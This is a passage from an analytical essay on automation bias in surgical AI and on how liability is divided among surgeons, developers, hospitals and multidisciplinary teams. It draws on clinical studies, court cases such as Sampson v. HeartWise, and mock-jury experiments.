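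Using a formula to combine the surgeon's own estimate with the tool's looks more promising. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients. Five of them tested such a formula, which on average scored 0.07 higher than surgeons and 0.04 higher than the tool. In one American study of 216 patients, consultants scored 0.72 at predicting complications, an established risk score reached 0.83, and the two together reached 0.86. The gains were small, and in one study the researchers tuned the formula on the same patients they used to test it. Most of the tools were conventional scores, and the review found only two AI tools, neither of which stood out.

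When a formula combines the surgeon's estimate with the software's, the surgeon makes theirs before the software can influence it. The two estimates' errors also partly cancel when they are in opposite directions. In a study of leg amputations, consultants predicted 1.81 times as many deaths as occurred, while a standard score predicted 0.55 times as many. The combined prediction was 0.85 times the true number, but it ranked individual patients by risk no better than the consultants had.

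Surgeons overestimated deaths soon after surgery in five of the six studies where Yang and colleagues could check. That tendency would have protected the aneurysm patient, because the tool underestimated her risk, but only if her surgeon had also estimated it.

The evidence is more mixed for choices between treatments. The chest surgeons who made fewer errors in choosing a procedure could inspect 3D models, but written advice may be harder to judge. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex cardiac surgery scenarios, then saw experts' answers and could change their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and granted it in only 2.59%, so their first impressions had been too favourable. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live test of a thyroid scanning tool in which 20 operators scanned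 the same five patients. Their decisions about whether to recommend a biopsy were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan, so users can cause the errors they are supposed to catch.

### Time pressure, confidence displays and judging first

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* predicts that time pressure will worsen automation bias in surgery. However, when Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under time pressure, wrong AI advice did not overturn correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

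Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe experiments with people who were not medical experts. When they had little time, participants who saw the AI's prediction at the start were less likely to move far enough away from a wrong one, and those who had already made a decision were less likely to change it.

Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians limited time to decide whether injured children in written cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants made more correct decisions when shown AI information and recommendations than with no AI, even though the recommendations were sometimes wrong. The advice appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view. Time pressure is therefore a poor reason to keep AI out of emergencies, though it makes the timing of the advice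 worth considering.

The evidence for displaying the software's confidence comes mostly from outside medicine. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying confidence helped users follow correct suggestions and resist wrong ones, as did questions that prompted them to reflect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants in one task recovered from AI errors most often when they saw predicted probabilities, but the differences could have been due to chance. A risk score is already a probability, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that one shown to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. For the aneurysm patient, "3.14%" would have been more misleading than "3%". Adding a confidence range might not have helped, because if the tool had no information about frailty, it could have shown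 a narrow range around the wrong number.

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer makes them less likely to accept it, but Mastrianni and colleagues note that this can happen whether the answer is right or wrong. If it lowered both acceptance rates in the gallbladder experiment by ten percentage points, reviewers would reject about five wrong suggestions per 100 cases instead of four, and about 30 correct ones instead of 21. Users also tend to find systems that make them decide first less useful.

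The case for surgeons making their own judgement before seeing the tool's is stronger with risk estimates, because the surgeon's number contains information that the tool may lack. But judging first does not guarantee a good decision. The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and the doctors who predicted blood needs for surgery also moved about halfway towards the AI's prediction. If the aneurysm surgeon had averaged a first estimate of 8% with the tool's 3%, the result would have been 5.5%, and the operation would still have looked safer than watching. Only a first estimate above 9% would have kept the average above the 6% risk of rupture.

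Experience helps clinicians catch an AI tool's errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience may protect surgeons even less when all they have is a score.

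Clinicians who doubt a recommendation may still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. This makes it harder to rely on surveys in which doctors predict that they would overrule AI.

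### Who should answer for a missed error

The traditional view treats the surgeon as the last safeguard against harm. If surgeons miss six in ten of the tool's errors, that safeguard often fails, and the argument for blaming them is weaker than it looks. The duty to explain the decision remains, because it does not depend on how many errors surgeons catch.

Defenders can reply that automation bias is well known, and a surgeon who uses these tools must guard against it. Hashimoto and colleagues regard passively accepting a wrong recommendation as a form of abdication. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists emphasising human accountability as a possible way to reduce the bias, so holding surgeons answerable might make them more careful.

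This reply is convincing about precautions. A surgeon can write down an estimate before opening the calculator, find out which facts it uses, and take more time over a planned operation. But a surgeon who knows about the bias still may not know which output is wrong. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes that people can reduce the bias but cannot reliably remove it. Its example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who uses an AI system for chest pain because the department's guideline tells her to, and who controls neither the guideline nor her workload. Blaming her would be fair if she skipped a check she had time to make, but much less fair if she made the check and the software still misled her.

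By that standard, the aneurysm surgeon does badly in the basic case, because the operation was planned and there was time to ask about frailty. The same precautions would not have helped the patient with the rare, hidden combination of conditions.

Blaming surgeons only for accepting wrong advice would teach them to reject more of the tool's advice, including advice that would have saved patients. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-validated tool without good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically.

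The findings do more to strengthen the case against developers and hospitals that treat human review as a complete safeguard. A developer that tells clinicians to verify every output should know how often they catch errors. It can find out by giving surgeons some deliberately wrong outputs before release, and STITCHES recommends testing guidance tools for automation bias before clinical use. Suppressing outputs likely to mislead may also help, and researchers in the knee study estimated that this could reduce automation bias by 41.7%. Hospitals control the length of appointments, and often whether surgeons see the tool's estimate before recording their own. The company's silence in the developer variant looks worse because it left surgeons to discover a weakness they would probably miss.

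If surgeons as a group miss the tool's errors at a measurable rate, the people who design the review can plan for those misses, even though nobody can say which patient will be harmed. This weakens the plausible argument that nobody can fairly be blamed when automation bias leads a careful surgeon to accept an error from a decent tool. An agreement between the parties could require the developer to publish how many wrong outputs surgeons accepted in testing, and the hospital to record the surgeon's first estimate, the tool's output and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping these records in its own field. An investigator could then see whether the tool's error changed the surgeon's mind or confirmed a mistake the surgeon had already made.

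## How courts and juries assign blame

Courts have decided few cases in which a clinician relied on software and a patient was harmed. The best-known American ruling, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023), concerned heart screening at a family clinic. The software compared test results with set protocols, so the case is relevant to surgical AI only by analogy.

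### A normal report and a death

The opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, reproduced by FindLaw, concerns the death of Joshua Sampson, who was 29 when he visited a clinic in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic ran tests and sent the data to HeartWise, whose software sorted results into "normal" and "abnormal". The report classed his heart ultrasound as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him that he was healthy. Seventeen days later he died of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

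According to a footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, one of the clinic's two doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. A technician had taken measurements from the film, and the software had classified them.

Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The appeals court upheld the ruling for HeartWise on negligence, partly because its licence said that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The law firm Hogan Lovells cites the case in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* as an example of a contract protecting a developer.

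The licence was only part of the court's reasoning. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols, but the widow had instead accused the company of misreading tests and missing a diagnosis, which was the doctors' work. Her own cardiology expert declined to criticise HeartWise, and testified that its program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a man of 29 through it. The court added that Alabama's malpractice statute governs complaints about medical care, and both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

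The court reversed the negligence judgment for the clinic and doctors because the trial court had ruled on that claim without their asking it to. One justice would have let the judgment stand because the widow had not first raised the mistake in the trial court. The reversal was procedural, so it leaves open whether a doctor may rely on a normal report. The court also revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, finding enough evidence that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to go. It did not decide whether the advertising was false.

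To avoid the widow's mistake, the aneurysm family's lawyers should allege that the tool's estimates were inaccurate for frail patients, and find an expert to say so. A licence like HeartWise's would not obviously defeat that claim, because the court left the company responsible for accuracy, among other things. In the developer variant, any advertisement promising reliable estimates for older patients might also support a fraud claim. The developer would probably answer, as the cardiologist did, that the surgeon had used a sound tool on the wrong patient.

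### Other software cases

To find out how courts handle such claims more generally, two Stanford researchers reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside healthcare. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, found that the medical cases fell into three groups:

- **Software that manages care or resources.** In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a confusing screen allegedly led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients accused a hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope, and could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice.
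- **Software that clinicians consult about a patient.** *Sampson* belongs here, as would the aneurysm case.
- **Software inside a device.** In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a human error in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine.

Patients in these cases struggled when they could show that software had failed but could not identify the design defect. This is a serious obstacle for someone injured by an opaque model. It may be smaller for the aneurysm family, since a jury can understand a specific defect such as the tool ignoring frailty. An overlay that misplaces an artery for no apparent reason would be harder to challenge.

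Mello and Guha also found that AI's uneven performance across patient groups makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted a particular output. That helps the aneurysm surgeon, though less than it would if the surgeon could not have seen that the patient was frail. Courts did not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so lawyers will cite *Sampson* in AI cases even though that case involved set protocols.

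Federal law also bars patients from bringing some kinds of injury claim in state courts over certain FDA-authorised devices. This protection mainly covers devices that passed the agency's most demanding review, which most AI devices have not. It also would not cover a risk score that is not regulated as a device.

A more recent surgical ruling settles little about AI. In July 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed some of a patient's claims against the maker of a robotic surgical guidance system but allowed him to amend his complaint (Mealey's, *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment*, 2026). The patient alleges that the system malfunctioned and injured him, and the judge held that his failure to cite the state's product liability statute did not defeat the case. The lawsuits over TruDi, the sinus navigation system, may eventually produce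 a ruling on AI.

### Mock juries and the missed brain bleed

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have turned to imaginary trials. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. Each participant read one of five versions. The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient.

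| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and its all-clears are wrong at a stated rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but its alarms are false at a stated rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which a radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case but was judged considerably more harshly when AI had found the problem. Bernstein warns that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. The radiologist was judged slightly less harshly when AI had also missed the problem than when there was no AI, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

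In the brain bleed case, learning the error rate cut support for the patient by 24 percentage points among jurors who knew that AI had found the bleed. In the lung cancer case, the drop was under six points and could be due to chance, so a lawyer could not rely on this evidence to defend a doctor.

Telling jurors what share of the software's alarms are false can help, because they are unlikely to work it out themselves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software finds 18 of them but raises a false alarm on 5% of the 980 healthy scans. It will raise 67 alarms, of which 49 are false, so a radiologist who overrides one is right nearly three times in four. But the patient in court is one of the 18, and a jury that hears only that "the computer found it" may think the radiologist was reckless to ignore the alarm.

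The team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist worked. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice.

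The second look found nothing and did not help the patient, so the jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for effort or for independent judgment. The study's design cannot distinguish between the two, and a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result might have earned the same credit. The difference matters for surgeons because writing down an estimate before opening a risk calculator takes a minute, while repeating a whole assessment takes much longer.

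The differences between versions are more useful than these percentages, which don't predict verdicts. The participants read short summaries, while real jurors hear rival experts and argue with one another. Most participants also sided with the patient even when the radiologist had used no AI, whereas juries in American malpractice trials find for the doctor more often than not.

### Earlier experiments that favoured following the AI

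Other researchers had found that following AI advice protects doctors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, used a scenario about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy, 900 mg every three weeks, or a dose five times as high. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that choice. A higher score implies less liability.

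In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They tested doctors as well as members of the public because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
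|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. This is unsurprising, because a doctor who rejected it went against both the software and usual practice. According to Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis, a doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives standard care should have a defence. But participants did not clearly judge that doctor more favourably than one who followed the AI's advice to give a fivefold dose (bottom two rows), and in 2020 they even preferred the doctor who followed it.

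That preference had almost disappeared by 2023, and the penalty for rejecting standard advice had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.7. Tacconelli and colleagues call their American results a replication, which is fair for the overall pattern. But the effect was much smaller, so jurors today may be less impressed by AI than jurors were in 2020.

These results mostly agree with Bernstein's, even though the headlines about one said that AI reduces doctors' liability and the headlines about the other said that it increases it. In both designs, the AI advice that doctors rejected turned out to be right, and participants held the rejection against them. The chemotherapy experiments had no version without AI, so they can show that accepting advice is safer for the doctor than rejecting it, but not whether a doctor is safer with AI than without it. Bernstein's experiment included that comparison and found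 that disagreeing with the AI clearly hurt the doctor, while agreeing with it did not clearly help unless jurors also heard how rarely the software missed anything.

There is still some disagreement about how much discretion doctors have. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the law leaves them discretion when AI recommends something unusual. Radiologists have less discretion in Bernstein's cases, perhaps because a bleed is either there or not, while two different doses can both be defensible. Doctors' discretion may also shrink over time. Tobia and colleagues expect the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as its use becomes common, and *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* raises the possibility of doctors becoming liable for ignoring AI once it is part of the standard of care.

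### Blame shifting to the doctor

*Calibrating AI Reliance* (Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers, 2025), a viewpoint article in *JAMA Health Forum*, argues that people blame doctors too readily because they see doctors as controlling the technology. It states that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" (quoted in Bettelheim, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, 2026). It notes that people consistently regarded doctors as more liable than AI vendors, the health systems that adopted the tools, or regulators. Elish called this pattern a moral crumple zone. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers describes "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians", because doctors must work out when to trust the software and when to overrule it.

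The article is an argument based on earlier research, and a survey of blame cannot support the word "unduly". People may blame the doctor most because the doctor did make the decision. Like Elish's objection, the argument is strongest in the developer variant.

Bernstein's experiments cannot show how jurors would divide blame among several defendants, because only the radiologist was on trial. Jurors who felt that somebody should compensate the patient could only hold the radiologist liable. A useful experiment would put the surgeon, hospital and developer on trial together, and vary who knew about the fault.

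### From radiology to surgery

None of the experiments described here had a surgeon as the defendant. Bernstein's findings probably apply best to overlays used during an operation. If software had coloured an artery on the screen and the surgeon cut it anyway, the jury could see the warning on the video, much as it could see a flagged bleed on a scan. A surgeon accused of trusting a wrong overlay would be in a different position, which the radiology cases did not test.

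The findings carry over less well to risk scores. A later scan or autopsy can prove that the AI was right about a bleed, but no single death can show that 3% was the right estimate. Jurors might still see a fatal rupture as proof that the tool was right if the surgeon had overruled it. But the surgeon would have advantages over a radiologist, because he or she had met the patient, could describe a frailty that the tool had never recorded, and had made the decision with the patient. The chemotherapy experiments are closer to this situation because they concern a choice of treatment, but their AI recommended a dose rather than estimating a risk.

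Fear of such trials can change care before any case reaches court. Bernstein told Bettelheim that one concern is defensive medicine, meaning extra scans and examinations that cost money and cause anxiety. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists surveyed worried about their legal position when they overrode the software, and 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess themselves. The survey did not measure whether they ordered more tests as a result.

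For a surgeon, the defensive choice may be an operation. Its pull depends on how often patients die as well as on how jurors react to each death, a distinction that Tobia and colleagues also draw. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every death led to a trial and that juries behaved as they did in the brain bleed case, siding with the family 50% of the time if the surgeon had agreed with the AI and 73% if the surgeon had overruled it. For 100 frail aneurysm patients:

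| The surgeon's choice | Deaths | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the 3% estimate and operates | 12 | 6.0 |
| Overrules the estimate and watches | 6 | 4.4 |

A surgeon who overrules the tool is in a worse legal position after any given death, but overruling it prevents enough deaths to be legally safer overall. The surgeon's interest conflicts with the patient's only when the risks of the two options are closer. If the true risk of surgery were 8%, operating on 100 patients would lead to eight deaths and four lost court cases, so the surgeon would be legally safer operating even though watching would save two lives. On these assumptions, the conflict exists whenever the risk of surgery is between 6% and about 8.7%.

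In practice, the range could be narrower or disappear. A family is probably more likely to sue over a death in hospital the day after surgery than over a rupture four years later, which would lead a surgeon who fears a lawsuit to monitor the patient instead of operating. Some defensive steps, such as a frailty assessment, are also good care.

### The AI record as evidence

How much a jury learns about the software depends on which records were kept. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions store AI findings permanently with the images. A patient's lawyer can then show that the software flagged a problem and the doctor dismissed it. The record can also protect the doctor if it shows that the software raised no alarm or that the doctor looked at the scan before seeing the software's result.

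A surgeon's own notes can also help either side. If the aneurysm surgeon had written down a first estimate of 8%, then seen the tool's 3% and operated, the family could argue that the surgeon had suspected the danger and abandoned a sound judgment because of the tool. If the surgeon had recorded no first estimate, they could argue that the surgeon had exercised no judgment. The surgeon's best protection would be a reason for operating recorded beforehand, for example that a frailty specialist had seen the patient and thought her fit for surgery. A jury is likely to find that more believable than an explanation written after the family has sued.

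Courts, like clinicians, need to interpret error rates carefully. If the surgeon had overruled the tool, the family's lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that the tool's predictions matched the total number of deaths. To defend the decision, the surgeon would need the separate figures for frail patients. Bernstein's experiment gave jurors a single error rate for the software, so it does not show whether jurors would follow an argument about a subgroup.

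The hospital or the developer may hold the most important records. In the hospital variant, the proof is the hospital's comparison of predictions with deaths. Many American states protect hospitals' internal reviews of care from use in lawsuits so that staff will speak frankly. The family might therefore have to rebuild the comparison from individual patients' records. Such laws generally do not protect those records, but analysing them would take money and an expert. In the developer variant, a court could order the company to hand over its test results. The company might then settle on condition that the family keep the results confidential, and surgeons at other hospitals would go on using the 3% estimate.

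## Whether multidisciplinary teams improve accountability

Courts consider a decision only after a patient has been harmed. Many writers on surgical AI want a multidisciplinary group to examine it earlier, but they use that phrase for two different groups. A multidisciplinary team would discuss whether the aneurysm patient should have surgery. An oversight committee of surgeons, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and sometimes patients would decide whether her surgeon should have the risk tool.

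In *The ethical considerations of integrating artificial intelligence into surgery*, Arjomandi Rad, Vardanyan and colleagues (2025) want multidisciplinary groups for both treatment decisions and oversight. They expect AI to help heart teams take account of all the available evidence, and they want ethicists, clinicians, data scientists, policymakers and patients to deal with the ethical problems together. Each type of group needs its own supporting evidence, because a team discussing one patient's treatment cannot discover from that case that a tool fails in frail patients, and an oversight committee never meets the patient.

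### AI advice in treatment meetings

One argument for clinical teams is that specialists notice different things. A surgeon may concentrate on the shape of the aneurysm while an anaesthetist worries about whether the patient would survive the anaesthetic. Members also have to give their reasons aloud in meetings, so colleagues can challenge them. *Process quality of decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer team meetings* (2017) reports mixed evidence on whether such meetings improve decisions and patient outcomes, although one systematic review linked them to better diagnoses and treatment recommendations.

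Most research on AI in these meetings compares a language model's recommendations with the team's. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, gave ChatGPT the details of 30 patients who had already had cancer surgery at a German hospital. (A tumour board is a multidisciplinary team for cancer.) A surgical oncologist worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient. ChatGPT fully matched the guidelines in 21 cases, and so did the board, but these were not the same 21:

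| | Board matched the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT matched the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| ChatGPT departed from it | 4 | 5 |

If the departures had been unrelated, ChatGPT and the board would both have departed from the guidelines in about three of the 30 cases (30% of 30%). They both did so in five. The difference could be due to chance in such a small study. Krollmann and colleagues suggest that the shared departures reflect complex cases in which doctors have some discretion, which is plausible, but ChatGPT and the board could also have made the same mistakes. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not test which treatment worked better.

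Agreement can also be high simply because a team usually chooses the same treatment. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a 2026 study of liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancers, models agreed with the team about 60% to 70% of the time. The team had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of its 107 decisions, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed 72% of the time.

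How often a model agrees with a tumor board depends on the model and what it can consult. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026) found substantial agreement with the board for one model and much less for a more cautious one. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026), Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model with access to guidelines, agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, a medical model without that access. Newer models may well agree more often, but that would not prove their advice right.

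In the aneurysm case, suppose a team accepts the 3% estimate and follows the usual rule of operating when surgery is less risky than watching. Software that applied the same rule to the same estimate would always agree with the team, and both would be wrong about every frail patient. Tracking outcomes for the patients on whom the team and the software disagreed would be a better test than measuring how often they agree.

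Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, came closer to testing whether AI helps a real meeting. A head and neck cancer board in Mainz, Germany, discussed 17 patients as usual and reached a decision on each before seeing recommendations from two language models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

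The board changed one decision, after a model pointed out an unexpected finding on a scan that nobody had followed up. But the models also made mistakes, such as ignoring a patient's earlier radiotherapy. Board members judged the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other. They had already decided when they saw the advice, so the study cannot show how many of those hazards they would have caught if they had seen it before deciding.

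### Whether three reviewers are better than one

If one surgeon misses an error, a colleague may catch it. In the experiment with mock gallbladder overlays, surgeons rejected about 39% of the wrong suggestions and 23% of the correct ones. Suppose three reviewers each catch 39% of errors. If they judge independently, all three miss an error about 23% of the time (0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61), so at least one of them catches 77% of errors. If the output influences them all in the same way and they miss the same errors, together they catch only 39%, the same as one reviewer.

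What the team does with an objection matters too:

| Who reviews the output | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 39% | 23% |
| Three independent reviewers, any one can reject | 77% | 54% |
| Three independent reviewers, majority decides | 34% | 13% |
| Three reviewers swayed alike | 39% | 23% |

A majority vote stops fewer errors than a single reviewer, because most reviewers miss any given error and outvote the one who noticed. Giving everyone a veto catches most errors but also rejects more than half of the good advice. The sensible course is to treat one member's objection as a reason to check further, for example by asking for a frailty assessment, rather than as a veto.

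Members of real teams are probably only partly independent of one another. Different specialists are less likely to make the same mistake, but they often read the same case summary. If an AI-written summary omits the patient's two falls, an anaesthetist and a geriatrician may both miss her frailty. Asking the same software several times does not replace independent reviewers. Krollmann and colleagues ran ChatGPT three times on each case and took the majority answer. About 26% of the single answers departed from the guidelines. If those departures had been independent, the majority answer would have departed from the guidelines in about five of the 30 cases, but it did so in nine.

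Critics also object that people in a group take less care because they expect somebody else to check. By the same arithmetic, three independent reviewers would do worse than one only if working in a group cut the share of errors each catches from 39% to below about 15%. Nobody has measured how far surgeons' vigilance falls in a meeting that uses AI.

The effect on accountability is easier to see. In *Rapid diagnostic pathways for suspected colorectal cancer* (2015), a British general practitioner complained that a team meeting "brings lack of ownership" and makes it hard to know who is in charge. A surgeon in the same study described patients getting lost as they were referred from one meeting to another. The haematologists in *Multidisciplinary team meetings in Hematology* (2023), by contrast, saw shared responsibility as a benefit. They also said that doctors rarely rejected the meeting's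 conclusion in favour of another treatment, and that such disagreements were associated with tense relationships. A surgeon who doubts the AI tool may therefore find it harder to overrule once colleagues have endorsed its estimate.

### Who answers for a team's decision in England

A patient in England cannot sue a multidisciplinary team. In *Are multidisciplinary teams a legal shield or just a clinical comfort blanket?*, Howard, Zhong and Scott (2018) explain that the team, unlike a company, has no legal identity, and that the law holds individuals responsible. They argue that members can owe a patient a duty of care even if they never meet her or speak at the meeting. But each member is responsible only for matters within their own expertise, so a cardiologist would not answer for the surgeons' choice of technique.

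The clinician in charge of the patient must also give the meeting accurate and complete information, carry out the plan, and explain it to the patient, including any disagreement within the team. The Vascular Society, which represents specialists in blood vessel surgery, published advice on this by Natalie Hayes, a medico-legal adviser at the Medical Defence Union. In *MDT decision-making* (2013), Hayes writes that the General Medical Council often regards the team's leader as whoever is responsible for checking that the patient's interests are considered. This is usually the named consultant, and often the surgeon who will operate. The other members must still be able to justify their own part.

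Sappideen (2015), in *Medical teams and the standard of care in negligence*, likewise finds no basis for holding a team liable as a group under common law, the judge-made law that England shares with countries such as Australia. One person can be liable for another's conduct only under specific rules, such as an employer's liability for its staff. But Sappideen thinks courts could expect any competent professional to work well in a team, which includes checking colleagues' work. An anaesthetist who saw that the aneurysm patient was frail and said nothing might then have fallen short of the expected standard.

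In *HQA v Newcastle-upon-Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust*, Webb (2025) ruled on a claim against a hospital's governing body over an operation that did not involve AI. A 25-year-old woman with a congenital heart condition needed repeat heart surgery. Five cardiologists, three surgeons and three registrars (senior trainees) met and agreed on the operation. While opening her breastbone, the surgeon accidentally cut her aorta, and she suffered a serious brain injury before the team could connect her to a heart-lung machine.

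The High Court judge held that the surgeon was negligent in preparing for the cut, but not in making it. Scans showed the enlarged aorta within 3 mm of the breastbone, so the surgeon should have exposed blood vessels in the groin beforehand to make an emergency connection quicker. The judge also found failings in how the hospital and the surgeon had obtained the patient's consent. The meeting's support for the operation did not answer these criticisms, because the meeting had decided which procedures she needed, while the claim was about how the surgeon prepared for them and what she was told.

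A team's approval would probably help the aneurysm surgeon more, because the patient's family would be complaining about the choice to operate. Howard and colleagues think a patient would find it harder to discredit a decision made by a ten-member team than one made by a single clinician. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Determining Reliability in Clinical Negligence Litigation* (2025), suggests calling team members as witnesses to show how well they supported a patient. But the approval would help little if the surgeon had not told the meeting that the patient was frail. If everyone knew and still accepted the 3% figure, the anaesthetist might bear more responsibility than the radiologist, whose expertise is in reading scans.

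Many doctors seem not to know that they can be individually liable for a team's decisions. Karas and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which only 48% of doctors who took part in multidisciplinary team meetings knew this. People who think the team will answer for a decision have less reason to question it.

### What an oversight committee does

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that hospital departments often buy AI tools separately, so nobody sees all the risks, and they favour central oversight. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), on AI in radiology and image-guided neurosurgery, adds that a regulator's authorisation does not establish that a product is ready for use in a particular hospital. A committee can assess whether it is ready. It can also stop a tool's use across the hospital, which an individual surgeon cannot do.

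There is broad agreement about who should belong to a multidisciplinary team. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026), a systematic review, collected recommendations that appeared in more than one published framework, including one for a committee of data scientists, developers, clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patients. O'Keeffe (2026), in *The digital scalpel*, wants hospitals to make collaboration between clinicians and engineers routine, but insists that the surgeon who acts remains responsible. On that view, a committee makes more people accountable for the tool without reducing the surgeon's responsibility.

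Hospitals already do parts of this work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes a hospital whose medical directors jointly approved a language model for its records system, after doctors from several specialties had helped to develop it. Before the launch, clinicians examined a test version in a one-hour session. Clinicians can find a confusing screen in that time, but they would not discover that a risk tool underestimates deaths in one group of patients.

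*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system with more thorough testing and monitoring. PACS-AI runs image-reading models on the hospital's own computers, and its developers assessed it under Québec's health privacy law. Each new model first runs in silent mode, processing real patients' images without showing clinicians the results. Once a model is in use, the platform logs every input and output, the time, the model's version and what the clinician did with the result. Doctors can rate any output, and a bad rating opens a questionnaire about the reason. A hospital could test a surgical risk score silently in the same way, as long as somebody later compared its estimates with actual deaths.

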